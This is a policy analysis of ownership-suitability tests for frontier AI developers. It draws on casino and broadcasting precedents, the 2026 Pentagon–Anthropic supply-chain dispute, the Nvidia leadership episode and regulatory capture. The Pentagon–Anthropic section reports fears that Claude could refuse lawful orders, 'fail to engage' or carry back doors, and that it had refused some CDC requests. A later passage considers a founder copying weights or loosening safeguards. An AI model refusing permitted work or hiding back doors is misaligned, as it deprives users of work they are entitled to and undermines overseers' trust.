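Suspending votes would achieve little if the founder remained chief executive. SpaceX's charter, as the company summarizes it, allows Musk to be removed as chief executive or chair only if holders of a majority of the Class B votes approve. If an authority suspended his votes, the other Class B holders still could not reach a majority unless the law excluded his shares from the count. The authority would need a separate power to have him removed from his job. According to Justia's *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2022), when Nevada's gaming commission revokes the license of an employee who needs one, the company must dismiss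 that person from any post that requires a license and deny them significant influence over its operations.

### James Packer and Steve Wynn

A person can leave a company's board and still run the company. James Packer had left the board of Crown Resorts, an Australian casino operator, before the retired judge Patricia Bergin investigated whether the company was fit to open a casino in Sydney. Her February 2021 report found that Packer had steered Crown's operations from a distance (The New Daily, 2021) and that the company's conduct had facilitated money laundering for at least five years.

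Packer was still Crown's largest shareholder, with 36%. Bergin called for the chief executive and key directors to go (BusinessLIVE, *Billionaire's dream casino in Sydney hangs in the balance*, 2021), and for Packer to need special permission to hold more than 10%. The former judge Ray Finkelstein led a second inquiry, into Crown's Melbourne casino. In *Chapter 20* of the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, he found that Packer and his private company, CPH, were unsuitable to be associates of the casino because of their close involvement in Crown's misconduct. He recommended that, with some exceptions, nobody should hold 5% or more of Crown, with the limit applying to CPH from September 2024.

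CPH had argued that it wasn't legally an associate of the Melbourne casino. A cap on shares applies whether or not anyone can prove influence, so it makes that argument pointless. The American investment firm Blackstone bought the whole of Crown in 2022, so Packer left before the 2024 date. At Company A, a similar cap would have to count votes rather than shares.

Steve Wynn left much faster. He was the founder, chairman and chief executive of Wynn Resorts, a Las Vegas casino company, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported allegations of sexual misconduct against him in January 2018. He denied them, but resigned within two weeks and had sold all his shares by the end of March. Regulators later fined the company $20 million in Nevada and $35 million in Massachusetts for how it had handled the allegations, but let it keep its license in both states. The risk of losing those licenses probably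 gave Wynn and the other directors a strong reason to separate quickly.

Nevada then tried to discipline Wynn himself. His lawyers argued that the state had no authority over him because he had left the industry. The dispute lasted until July 2023, when Wynn agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $10 million and stay out of Nevada gambling. An AI statute could avoid that argument by keeping former owners under the authority's jurisdiction for some years. Jurisdiction over people who have left may matter more in AI than in gambling, because a former AI executive might still have a copy of a model.

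### Would an authority really revoke the license?

Finkelstein called Crown Melbourne's conduct "illegal, dishonest, unethical and exploitative", as SBS reported, and found the company unsuitable to hold its license. Yet he recommended letting it operate for two more years under a government-appointed special manager. According to the Victorian Government's *Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence*, immediate cancellation would not have been in the state's best interests. A US authority would find it far harder to cut off a developer with hundreds of millions of users, including hospitals and government offices, than to close a single casino. A founder who knew this could assume that the authority would not carry out a threat to revoke the license.

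Victoria tried to make its threat to Crown more believable by making loss of the license the default. Crown would lose its license after two years unless it had become suitable again and, according to Vixio's *'Disgraceful' Crown Melbourne Leashed After Stay Of Execution*, also if the regulator could not reach a decision. The government also raised the maximum fine from A$1 million to A$100 million. In 2024, when Crown had a new owner and mostly new management, the regulator let it keep its license. Crown's recovery may mean that the threat worked, but it is also consistent with the state never having been willing to carry it out.

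If the permission were split, an AI authority could suspend Company A's right to train and release new models while letting customers keep using the ones it had already approved. The authority could realistically carry out this threat because hospitals and other customers would notice little at first. If Company A normally released a model every six months, a year's suspension would put it about two models behind its rivals. The other shareholders would then have good reason to press the founder to leave, but the founder, with 52.6% of the votes, could ignore them until the authority appointed a trustee.

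The service could continue even after full revocation. If a lender without the right licenses takes over a Nevada casino and the old license lapses, the state's gaming commission can ask a court to appoint a supervisor to keep the casino running. A supervisor could similarly keep Company A's existing models available until a licensed company took them over. But this plan depends on the staff staying, and they might side with the founder, as OpenAI's staff did with Altman. If they then resigned, the supervisor might have trouble keeping a model secure, let alone useful.

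### Who secures the models during a forced sale?

The riskiest time is between the first warning to the founder and the loss of their access. English law gives a sitting club owner at least 14 days to respond before the football regulator finds them unsuitable. Under a similar rule, Company A's founder could use that time to copy the weights. If the authority had evidence that the founder might do so, it should be able to suspend their access immediately and hold a hearing within days. The founder could keep their shares, salary and votes until the hearing, which would limit the harm if the authority was wrong.

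A trustee chosen to sell shares may know nothing about computer security. Company A's security team should therefore stay in place and report to a temporary officer instead of the founder. Copying a model or loosening its safeguards could require the consent of the security chief, the temporary officer and an outside engineer. An AI authority would also need to appoint the temporary officer quickly, and it could follow Nevada's example. There, any three members of the gaming commission can authorize a bankruptcy trustee to keep a casino open in an emergency, and the commission can withdraw that permission without a hearing.

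Someone also has to pay a developer's security staff while its owner is being replaced. CNA's *New regulator could remove 'rogue' owners faster, says Fair Game* describes how players and staff at Sheffield Wednesday, an English football club, went unpaid under its owner, Dejphon Chansiri. He put the club into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2025, and the English Football League later barred him from owning or directing its clubs for three years. A £47.8 million takeover fell through in February 2026, leaving the club still looking for a buyer. Fair Game has proposed that the football regulator hold funds to cover a club's liabilities while removing a bad owner.

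A frontier developer needs such a reserve even more, because its owner may also be its main source of cash. If security, monitoring and the computers they run on cost Company A $20 million a month and a forced sale took nine months, the reserve would need to hold $180 million. The authority should collect this money when it grants the license, since an owner facing removal has little reason to contribute. The authority should not take a copy of the weights for safekeeping, because thieves would then have a second place to steal them from.

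## Could a government use the test to punish critics or protect allies?

An authority that can suspend a founder's votes, dismiss the founder and order a sale could use those powers against someone whose politics it dislikes. It could also approve an ally it should refuse. The United States had a dispute of each kind in 2026, even without a suitability test. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company publicly opposed it over military uses of AI, and Nvidia's board took back its chief executive after President Trump lobbied for him.

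### How an official could hide the motive

Suppose Company A's founder criticizes the president's surveillance policy, and an official reviews the company's license six months later. Under an open-ended standard like Nevada's, the official does not have to mention the criticism. The founder's reputation, associations and candor are all relevant, and over a long career someone will have complained about at least one of them. The official can write that the founder lacks candor, which may be true, and a judge would struggle to tell whether the decision was retaliation.

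Secret evidence makes the judge's job harder. If the official relies on an intelligence report linking one of the founder's investors to a foreign state, the founder may never see the report and so can't point out a mistake in it. The secrecy can be justified, for example to protect an informant. But if the official is an ordinary political appointee, a president can exploit the secrecy by appointing someone more willing to find a problem.

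The founder can foresee all this. If losing the license would cost Company A $20 billion, and the founder thinks that speaking out raises the chance of losing it by 5 percentage points, the expected cost of one speech is

0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion.

If a founder fears that an official will use the test to punish critics, keeping quiet is the sensible business decision, and so is accepting a government contract on terms the founder thinks dangerous. Because the official has done nothing, a court has no decision to review, and people outside the company may never learn why the founder went silent.

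### Character tests in the 1950s

American bar examiners once used character tests in this way. Rudolph Schware had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, used false names and been arrested several times, but no court had convicted him. In 1954, New Mexico's examiners refused to let him take the bar examination. The Supreme Court ruled in his favor in 1957, holding that a state could require good character but that its reasons for excluding someone had to have a rational connection with fitness to practice law.

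On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled for Raphael Konigsberg, whom California had rejected after he declined to say whether he had been a Communist. Justice Hugo Black warned that a requirement as vague as good moral character could become "a dangerous instrument for arbitrary and discriminatory denial" of the right to practice. California then rejected Konigsberg again, for obstructing its investigation by refusing to answer. The court upheld that decision in 1961 by five votes to four. Konigsberg joined the California bar in 1978, about 25 years after passing its examination.

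Konigsberg's second case matters for an AI statute because officials can use a duty to cooperate to exclude people they couldn't exclude under an openly political test. If the law obliged Company A's founder to answer every question, an official could ask about political donations and then refuse the founder for not replying. The statute would have to limit the questions as well as the grounds for refusal.

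Even a test limited to honesty would let hostile officials use a real lie as a pretext to punish a critic. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to take away the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing "fundamental defects" in his character. He had opposed a rushed program to build the hydrogen bomb, and the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was his enemy. Strauss received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's talks with his lawyers, who could not see some of the evidence against him. But Oppenheimer had also admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

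### Broadcasters under Nixon and Trump

A government that threatens a critic's license can do much of the harm without ever revoking it. In September 1972, while *The Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Richard Nixon told aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licenses. Within months, several groups that included Nixon's friends and fundraisers challenged the license renewals of the company's two Florida stations. Nobody proved that the White House had organized the challenges. The company kept both licenses, but its share price fell sharply and it spent more than $1 million on lawyers.

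The power to approve a sale gives officials similar leverage. In 2025, the media company Paramount needed the FCC to approve its $8 billion merger with Skydance, because it owned the CBS television stations. Trump was suing CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. Paramount settled for $16 million at the start of July. Later that month, the FCC approved the merger by two votes to one, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity programs.

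Paramount said the settlement was unrelated to the merger. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, defended the promises as a way to restore trust in the news. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, saw them as government control of journalism. The public-interest test in section 310(d) is broad enough to support Carr's reading. If Congress copied that test into an AI law, officials could ask a buyer of Company A to promise to change what the company's models tell users about politics.

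### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Before the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out, the Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn, the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude wasn't safe enough for either. According to the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon replied that it must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

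On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and told military contractors to end all business with it. He signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the day before.

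The government had security reasons. Michael wrote that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could hide biases or back doors. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned its use in a military operation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations.

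Anthropic answered that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the company had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the military operation.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. She found that the government had abandoned most of its technical case and was relying on a lack of "trust", based largely on Anthropic's public criticism. She also noted that the government had acted inconsistently. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he labeled it a danger, and Michael had emailed Amodei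 the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to Anthropic against the risk of judges managing military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25, they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

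| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's intent matter? | Yes | No, because a well-meaning supplier can also "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
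| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.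 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

The broader measures look much more like punishment than the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld. If the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse an order in combat, it could remove Claude from its weapons systems, but that fear would not explain why a company that sells boots to the army had to stop using Claude for its payroll. So the two rulings conflict less than they seem to, although the judges clearly disagreed about the motive.

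The government's argument about trust would be more dangerous in a licensing system. Under procurement law, officials who distrust a company's leaders can take away its government business, which Anthropic thought could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Under a developer license, the same finding could close the company. An open standard would also require officials to judge whether the leaders can be trusted, so an official who wrote "we cannot trust these people" would be applying the standard as written.

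### Releases that needed the government's approval

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models away from the public. Anthropic itself had announced in April that Mythos had unusually advanced cybersecurity abilities that could also help hackers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is highly critical of the administration, but accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly.

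On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested this. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Officials also delayed a model from OpenAI, which had signed a Pentagon contract after Anthropic's talks failed. This weakens the charge of retaliation, because it suggests that officials had a real concern about security. But OpenAI received only a request and waited 12 days, while Anthropic received a legal order. The public can't judge whether the models' capabilities justified the difference, because the administration did not publish its criteria. It also kept secret a voluntary framework for new models that it reportedly completed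 in August.

The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which a president abuses such a system by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other. Nobody has reported anything like this. But OpenAI's compliance is evidence of how companies behave, because the company agreed to a request that no statute required it to follow, two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor.

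Supporters of licensing can argue that a statute would be an improvement, since officials already control releases without published rules. That depends on whether the statute replaces these informal methods. If it doesn't, a president could pressure developers by threatening their licenses as well as by using export controls.

### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

Suppose a newspaper reports that intelligence officials believe a woman close to a chipmaker's chief executive is a foreign intelligence asset. She used to be an executive at a company accused of helping that foreign country obtain restricted chips. The chief executive admits an affair with her, then resigns after a report of another affair, with an employee. He returns to the job within 11 days. The claim that the woman worked for foreign intelligence remains an allegation, and no public finding says that he broke the law.

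Huang offered to return on November 17. That day, the board's chairman said the directors had unanimously accepted his resignation and did not intend to reinstate him (WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*). Trump then publicly called for his return, and over the weekend Vice President JD Vance urged directors to take him back. On November 23, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

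According to Trump, the attorney general had given an assurance that officials knew of nothing illegal Huang had done, and that reinstating him would not endanger security (Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Earlier that month, Trump had said the FBI was investigating. Nvidia's internal investigation of its compliance with export controls and several congressional inquiries were still under way.

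The board may have had good reasons of its own. Many employees and investors had signed a petition for Huang's return, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% on the day he came back. The administration was not uniformly lenient either, since on the same day the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of companies subject to trade restrictions. But Trump and Huang are close. In July 2025, after Huang argued his case in the Oval Office, the administration reversed its ban on selling one of Nvidia's chips to China (The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*). Five Democratic senators said that Americans "deserve to know" why the president had intervened.

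The attorney general's reported assurance would have amounted to a pass under a suitability test. The assurance might be correct, but outsiders had no evidence to check it or the intelligence officials' suspicion. A licensing authority loyal to the president could clear an ally in the same way, before the investigators finished.

Courts are also much worse at correcting favoritism than punishment. Anthropic could sue because the government had harmed it. If an authority wrongly approved Company A's founder, the public might be less safe, but no particular person would have an obvious right to sue. Broadcasting law partly solves this problem by allowing petitions to deny a license. But the most likely petitioners against an AI developer would be its competitors, who might fear reprisals too.

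### What the Constitution would require

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process would normally entitle Company A's founder to notice, reasons and a chance to reply before losing control. Courts decide how much procedure is necessary by weighing what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how much a hearing would burden the government. A founder facing a forced sale has a great deal to lose. In an emergency, however, courts allow the government to act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

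Judge Lin's ruling shows why it matters that a company sees the evidence against it before the government acts. Michael's memo relied on a misunderstanding of how Anthropic's technology works, which the company could easily have corrected if the Pentagon had shown it the memo before the designation. Anthropic learned the factual basis only after it sued.

Due process helps less when the evidence is secret. The president ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its American wind-farm projects on security grounds. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it, but that it had no right to see the classified evidence. A statute could go further by letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the classified file and argue for the founder without revealing its contents. Company A's overseas investor might have no due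 process rights, because the Constitution gives little protection to foreign companies with no American presence.

Winning a court challenge on procedural grounds may not help much. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors in the Pentagon's decision to label Hesai a "Chinese military company", but it left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

Under free-speech law, an applicant who claims retaliation must show that their speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech. In Company A's case, the authority might cite an old complaint about the founder's honesty and say that it would have acted on the complaint alone.

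Officials also may not use a regulator's power to make private companies punish a speaker. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it because of its gun advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if true, though an appeals court later ruled that the official was immune from damages. The same department will collect AI developers' ownership statements under New York's RAISE Act.

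The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. In 1946, the Supreme Court struck down an act of Congress that cut off the pay of three named officials accused of subversion. A law saying that Company A's founder may never own an AI developer would be vulnerable for the same reason. Replacing the founder's name with a description might not help if the description fitted nobody else. A general rule disqualifying people convicted of fraud would be much safer.

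This ban restricts only legislatures, so it would not have helped Anthropic against Trump's order or Hegseth's designation. Courts also allow laws that single out a company if their purpose is to prevent harm rather than to punish the company. In 2018, the D.C. Circuit upheld a statute that named Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company, and banned federal agencies from using its products.

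### Safeguards that worked and safeguards that failed

Narrow wording made a difference in 2026, when Anthropic won under the statute limited to adversaries and lost under the one that covers any person. A closed list of convictions would also have protected Schware, who had been arrested but never convicted. The list should exclude indictments, because a president who controls the prosecutors could have a critic indicted.

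A president can also use pardons to help an ally. In October 2025, Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain controls against money laundering. If a test disqualified owners only for listed convictions that still stood, a pardoned owner might pass. An AI statute should therefore let the authority consider the facts that the owner admitted or a court found.

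Written reasons helped expose a possible pretext once a court could compare them with other evidence. In the California case, the Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might switch off Claude during an operation, then relied on the risk of tampering in future versions. Judge Lin treated the change as a sign of pretext, but she also had angry posts by Trump and Hegseth. Published reasons would be less useful against a more careful official who kept quiet about the motive and chose a plausible complaint.

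Multi-member bodies have a poor record of stopping political decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission had five members with fixed terms, and four of them voted against Oppenheimer. On the FCC, Gomez recorded her objection to the Paramount conditions but could not prevent them. Fixed terms may also offer less protection than they appear to. In 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent commissions while they challenged their dismissals. Requiring at least one vote from each party for any refusal or forced sale would be a stronger check, because a president would need support from a member of the other party. It would also be harder to remove an unsuitable owner who had allies in one party.

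A deadline would have helped *The Washington Post*, whose opponents gained from delay, but not Anthropic, which had three days to accept Hegseth's terms. Officials justified that haste by claiming an urgent threat. An emergency suspension should expire within weeks unless the authority proves its case to a court.

Court review worked best of the safeguards, but unevenly. Judge Lin blocked the measures 27 days after Trump's post, before most of the threatened damage had occurred. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon and left its designation in force while the case continued. A statute could reduce this difference by requiring courts to decide the facts afresh instead of asking whether the authority's view was reasonable. Judges might still defer when officials mention war or intelligence. Full review would not have affected GPT-5.6, because OpenAI complied without going to court.

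The First Amendment already forbids the government from retaliating against speech, but in the Anthropic case the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. A useful ban on considering speech would therefore protect the refusal of government business as well as public criticism and political donations. It would have to exclude false statements to the authority from that protection, or a founder could defend a lie about a dangerous model as free speech. It should also not let people gain immunity from the test by criticizing the president shortly before a review.

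Safeguards in one law don't stop officials from using another. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once" against Anthropic. An official who could not refuse Company A's founder under a carefully written AI law might turn to export controls or procurement rules instead. Congress could bar officials from using those powers to override a suitability decision, but it would probably want an exception for real emergencies, which officials could try to interpret too broadly.

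Most of these protections are for applicants, so they would do little against favoritism. The authority should have to publish its reasons for approving people as well as refusing them, and finish any open investigation before it clears someone. It should also record every contact with the White House about a named applicant. That record might discourage a president from telephoning a commissioner about a friend. It would not have covered Vance's lobbying of Nvidia's directors, because he was pressuring a company, not a regulator.

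## Could the licensed companies capture the test?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. A captured suitability test would probably approve the leaders of established developers as a matter of routine and make newcomers wait. Officials who depend on a few companies for facts, money and future jobs can come to favor them without being bribed, while believing that each decision was reasonable.

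### Lobbying, expertise, jobs and fees

Companies can shape a test before the authority exists. Company A's lobbyists might ask Congress to exempt sitting owners, or to test only people with at least half the equity, which would leave out the founder. Lobbying costs very little compared with what is at stake. According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Anthropic alone earns about that much in an hour. The $7.5 million covers every subject they lobbied on, so it doesn't measure their interest in ownership rules.

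Once the authority exists, it may depend on the companies to explain their technology. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) that governments often don't know what questions to ask about AI and need the industry's help. The authority needs less of this help to test suitability than to test models, because accountants and former detectives can trace money and interview witnesses without it. But if the authority suspects that the founder lied about a dangerous model, it may need Company A's engineers to explain what the founder must have known.

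Officials may also hope to work for the companies later. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), later joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Paul Christiano worked at CAISI before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Neither move is evidence of wrongdoing. But in a suitability test, an official would be judging the chief executive of a possible future employer, who would remember the decision.

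Fees from a handful of companies create a more direct dependence. Suppose the authority costs $60 million a year and three developers share the bill equally. If it revoked one developer's license, it would lose $20 million, a third of its income. New York's RAISE Act already divides its office's costs among the large developers. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined but not introduced a National AI Charter Act that would fund a federal licensing authority from charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and charters would need reapproval every ten years. Each large company would have a strong reason to seek favor with the lawmakers who would vote on its charter.

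Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about these pressures for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials consider), 13 described advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, lopsided rules or none. The interviews are evidence of what informed people suspect, but they can't establish how often companies succeed.

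### Wheeler's case against licensing

Tom Wheeler has a different worry, that companies will welcome a license because it keeps competitors out. He chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017 and so ran perhaps the largest federal licensing program, with more than three million licenses. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he argues that a license protects its holder from competition, and that the holder uses the resulting profits to buy political influence and get rid of the duties that came with the license. He says this happened in broadcasting, where the industry persuaded officials to weaken or drop rules meant to promote fairness and a diversity of voices.

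The FCC's narrowing of its character test in 1986 may be another example of capture, although an agency that nobody had captured might have made the same change after the long RKO case.

Wheeler's analogy is weaker on scarcity. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the FCC sometimes has to turn away qualified applicants. An AI authority could license every developer that met its standard. The license would then enrich incumbents only to the extent that the cost and delay of getting one discouraged others. Wheeler does want AI regulated, and favors a new federal agency that would set standards of behavior for all developers, including those too small to need a license. Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, although his essay criticizes a licensing idea that Microsoft's president had supported.

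### Would drug-style approval suit a test of persons?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether drug regulation is a good model for AI licensing. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. This works for drugs because officials can identify the molecule, know which company is developing it, observe the trials and measure familiar dangers, such as liver damage, in large groups of patients.

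Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Developers keep modifying their models, officials may not see every test, and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to harms that have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell think the worst obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't think these obstacles are permanent, because drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

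A suitability test would avoid the identification problem, because a founder has one legal identity while a model may have hundreds of modified versions. But measurement would be even harder, because an AI authority would have perhaps 60 executives to study, while drug regulators have thousands of patients. The Connecticut research on lawyers also suggests that the authority would have only weak predictors of misconduct.

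Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval regulation may need an industry of a few large companies, because officials can keep track of them. Having so few companies makes capture easier. With three developers, the same lawyers and officials would meet in every case, and each company would pay a large share of the fees.

Their account of incentives is also less encouraging for a test of people. A drug company behaves well toward the regulator because it will soon need approval for another drug. Once the authority has approved Company A's founder, the founder may never need its approval again. Even drug companies often neglect duties that continue after approval. Five years after the drug approvals of 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 required follow-up studies. A founder could likewise neglect the conditions of an approval, unless the company had to renew its license and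 prove that it had met them.

### Who gains from a strict test?

Incumbents often benefit from strict rules that startups can't afford to follow. With a suitability test, however, the most obvious people to examine are the incumbents' own founders. Company A's founder, who has twice deceived regulators, might support an expensive security audit but would want the suitability test to exempt sitting owners or be too mild for anyone to fail. If sitting owners were exempt, the founder would benefit from a strict test, because only newcomers and buyers would have to take it.

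Delay would hurt a newcomer much more than fees. Suppose a startup has 20 people to vet and each costs $50,000 in lawyers and investigators. The total is $1 million, a small sum beside the cost of training a frontier model. If the startup spends $30 million a month on staff and reserved chips and has to wait six months before training, the wait costs

6 × $30 million = $180 million.

Startups also change owners more often. One that raised money every nine months, each time from a new investor who took more than 10% of the votes, would need four reviews in three years. If each review took 90 days, the startup would wait a total of 360 days for consent. Company A might need no review in that time, because its founder already has a majority of the votes. Some investors might avoid the startup and invest in a business that didn't require them to disclose their finances.

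The authority would probably learn most about a startup's founder from the founder's last employer, which in this industry is often an incumbent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever each started an AI company after leaving OpenAI. An incumbent could delay a new competitor with a truthful but one-sided reference.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI law in June 2026. Google's version would create a self-regulatory organization modeled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body, funded by the leading AI companies. It would test models before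 release and encourage companies to publish information about their models and keep them secure. The testing would be voluntary at first.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering such a regulator. The plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, would give AI and finance companies a larger role in setting safety standards (Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*). Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

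*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk, who agree on little, both called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful". They may have expected an industry-funded regulator to be gentle. But officials working without published criteria had just held back models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so almost any predictable system would have looked better to both companies.

In the autumn, OpenAI expanded its policy team (Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*) and asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and checks before deployment (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supported these stricter rules in public, and no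 report says that it tried to weaken the bill's clause on owners.

These proposals would leave the companies' leaders unvetted, as one would expect if the companies were setting the agenda. But most people outside the industry who have proposed licensing didn't propose vetting leaders either, so the omission is weak evidence of capture.

### Could rivals judge one another's leaders?

FINRA already excludes people as well as companies. Federal securities law disqualifies anyone convicted of a felony in the past ten years, among other grounds, and a brokerage needs FINRA's permission to employ a disqualified person. Because FINRA starts from a closed list of grounds, its members have little opportunity to use disqualification to punish competitors.

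Critics accuse FINRA of being too lenient. It can label a high-risk brokerage "restricted", but it didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year it had this power. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has a commercial interest in disputes with brokers, so its count isn't neutral, but a self-regulator that found no case in a year deserves some suspicion.

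In July 2026, FINRA's board had 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the 10 voted together, they would need only two public governors to join them for a majority. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that FINRA has since asked the SEC to approve an industry majority, which would undo a safeguard that followed a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. If the report is right, a public majority on an AI board might not last either.

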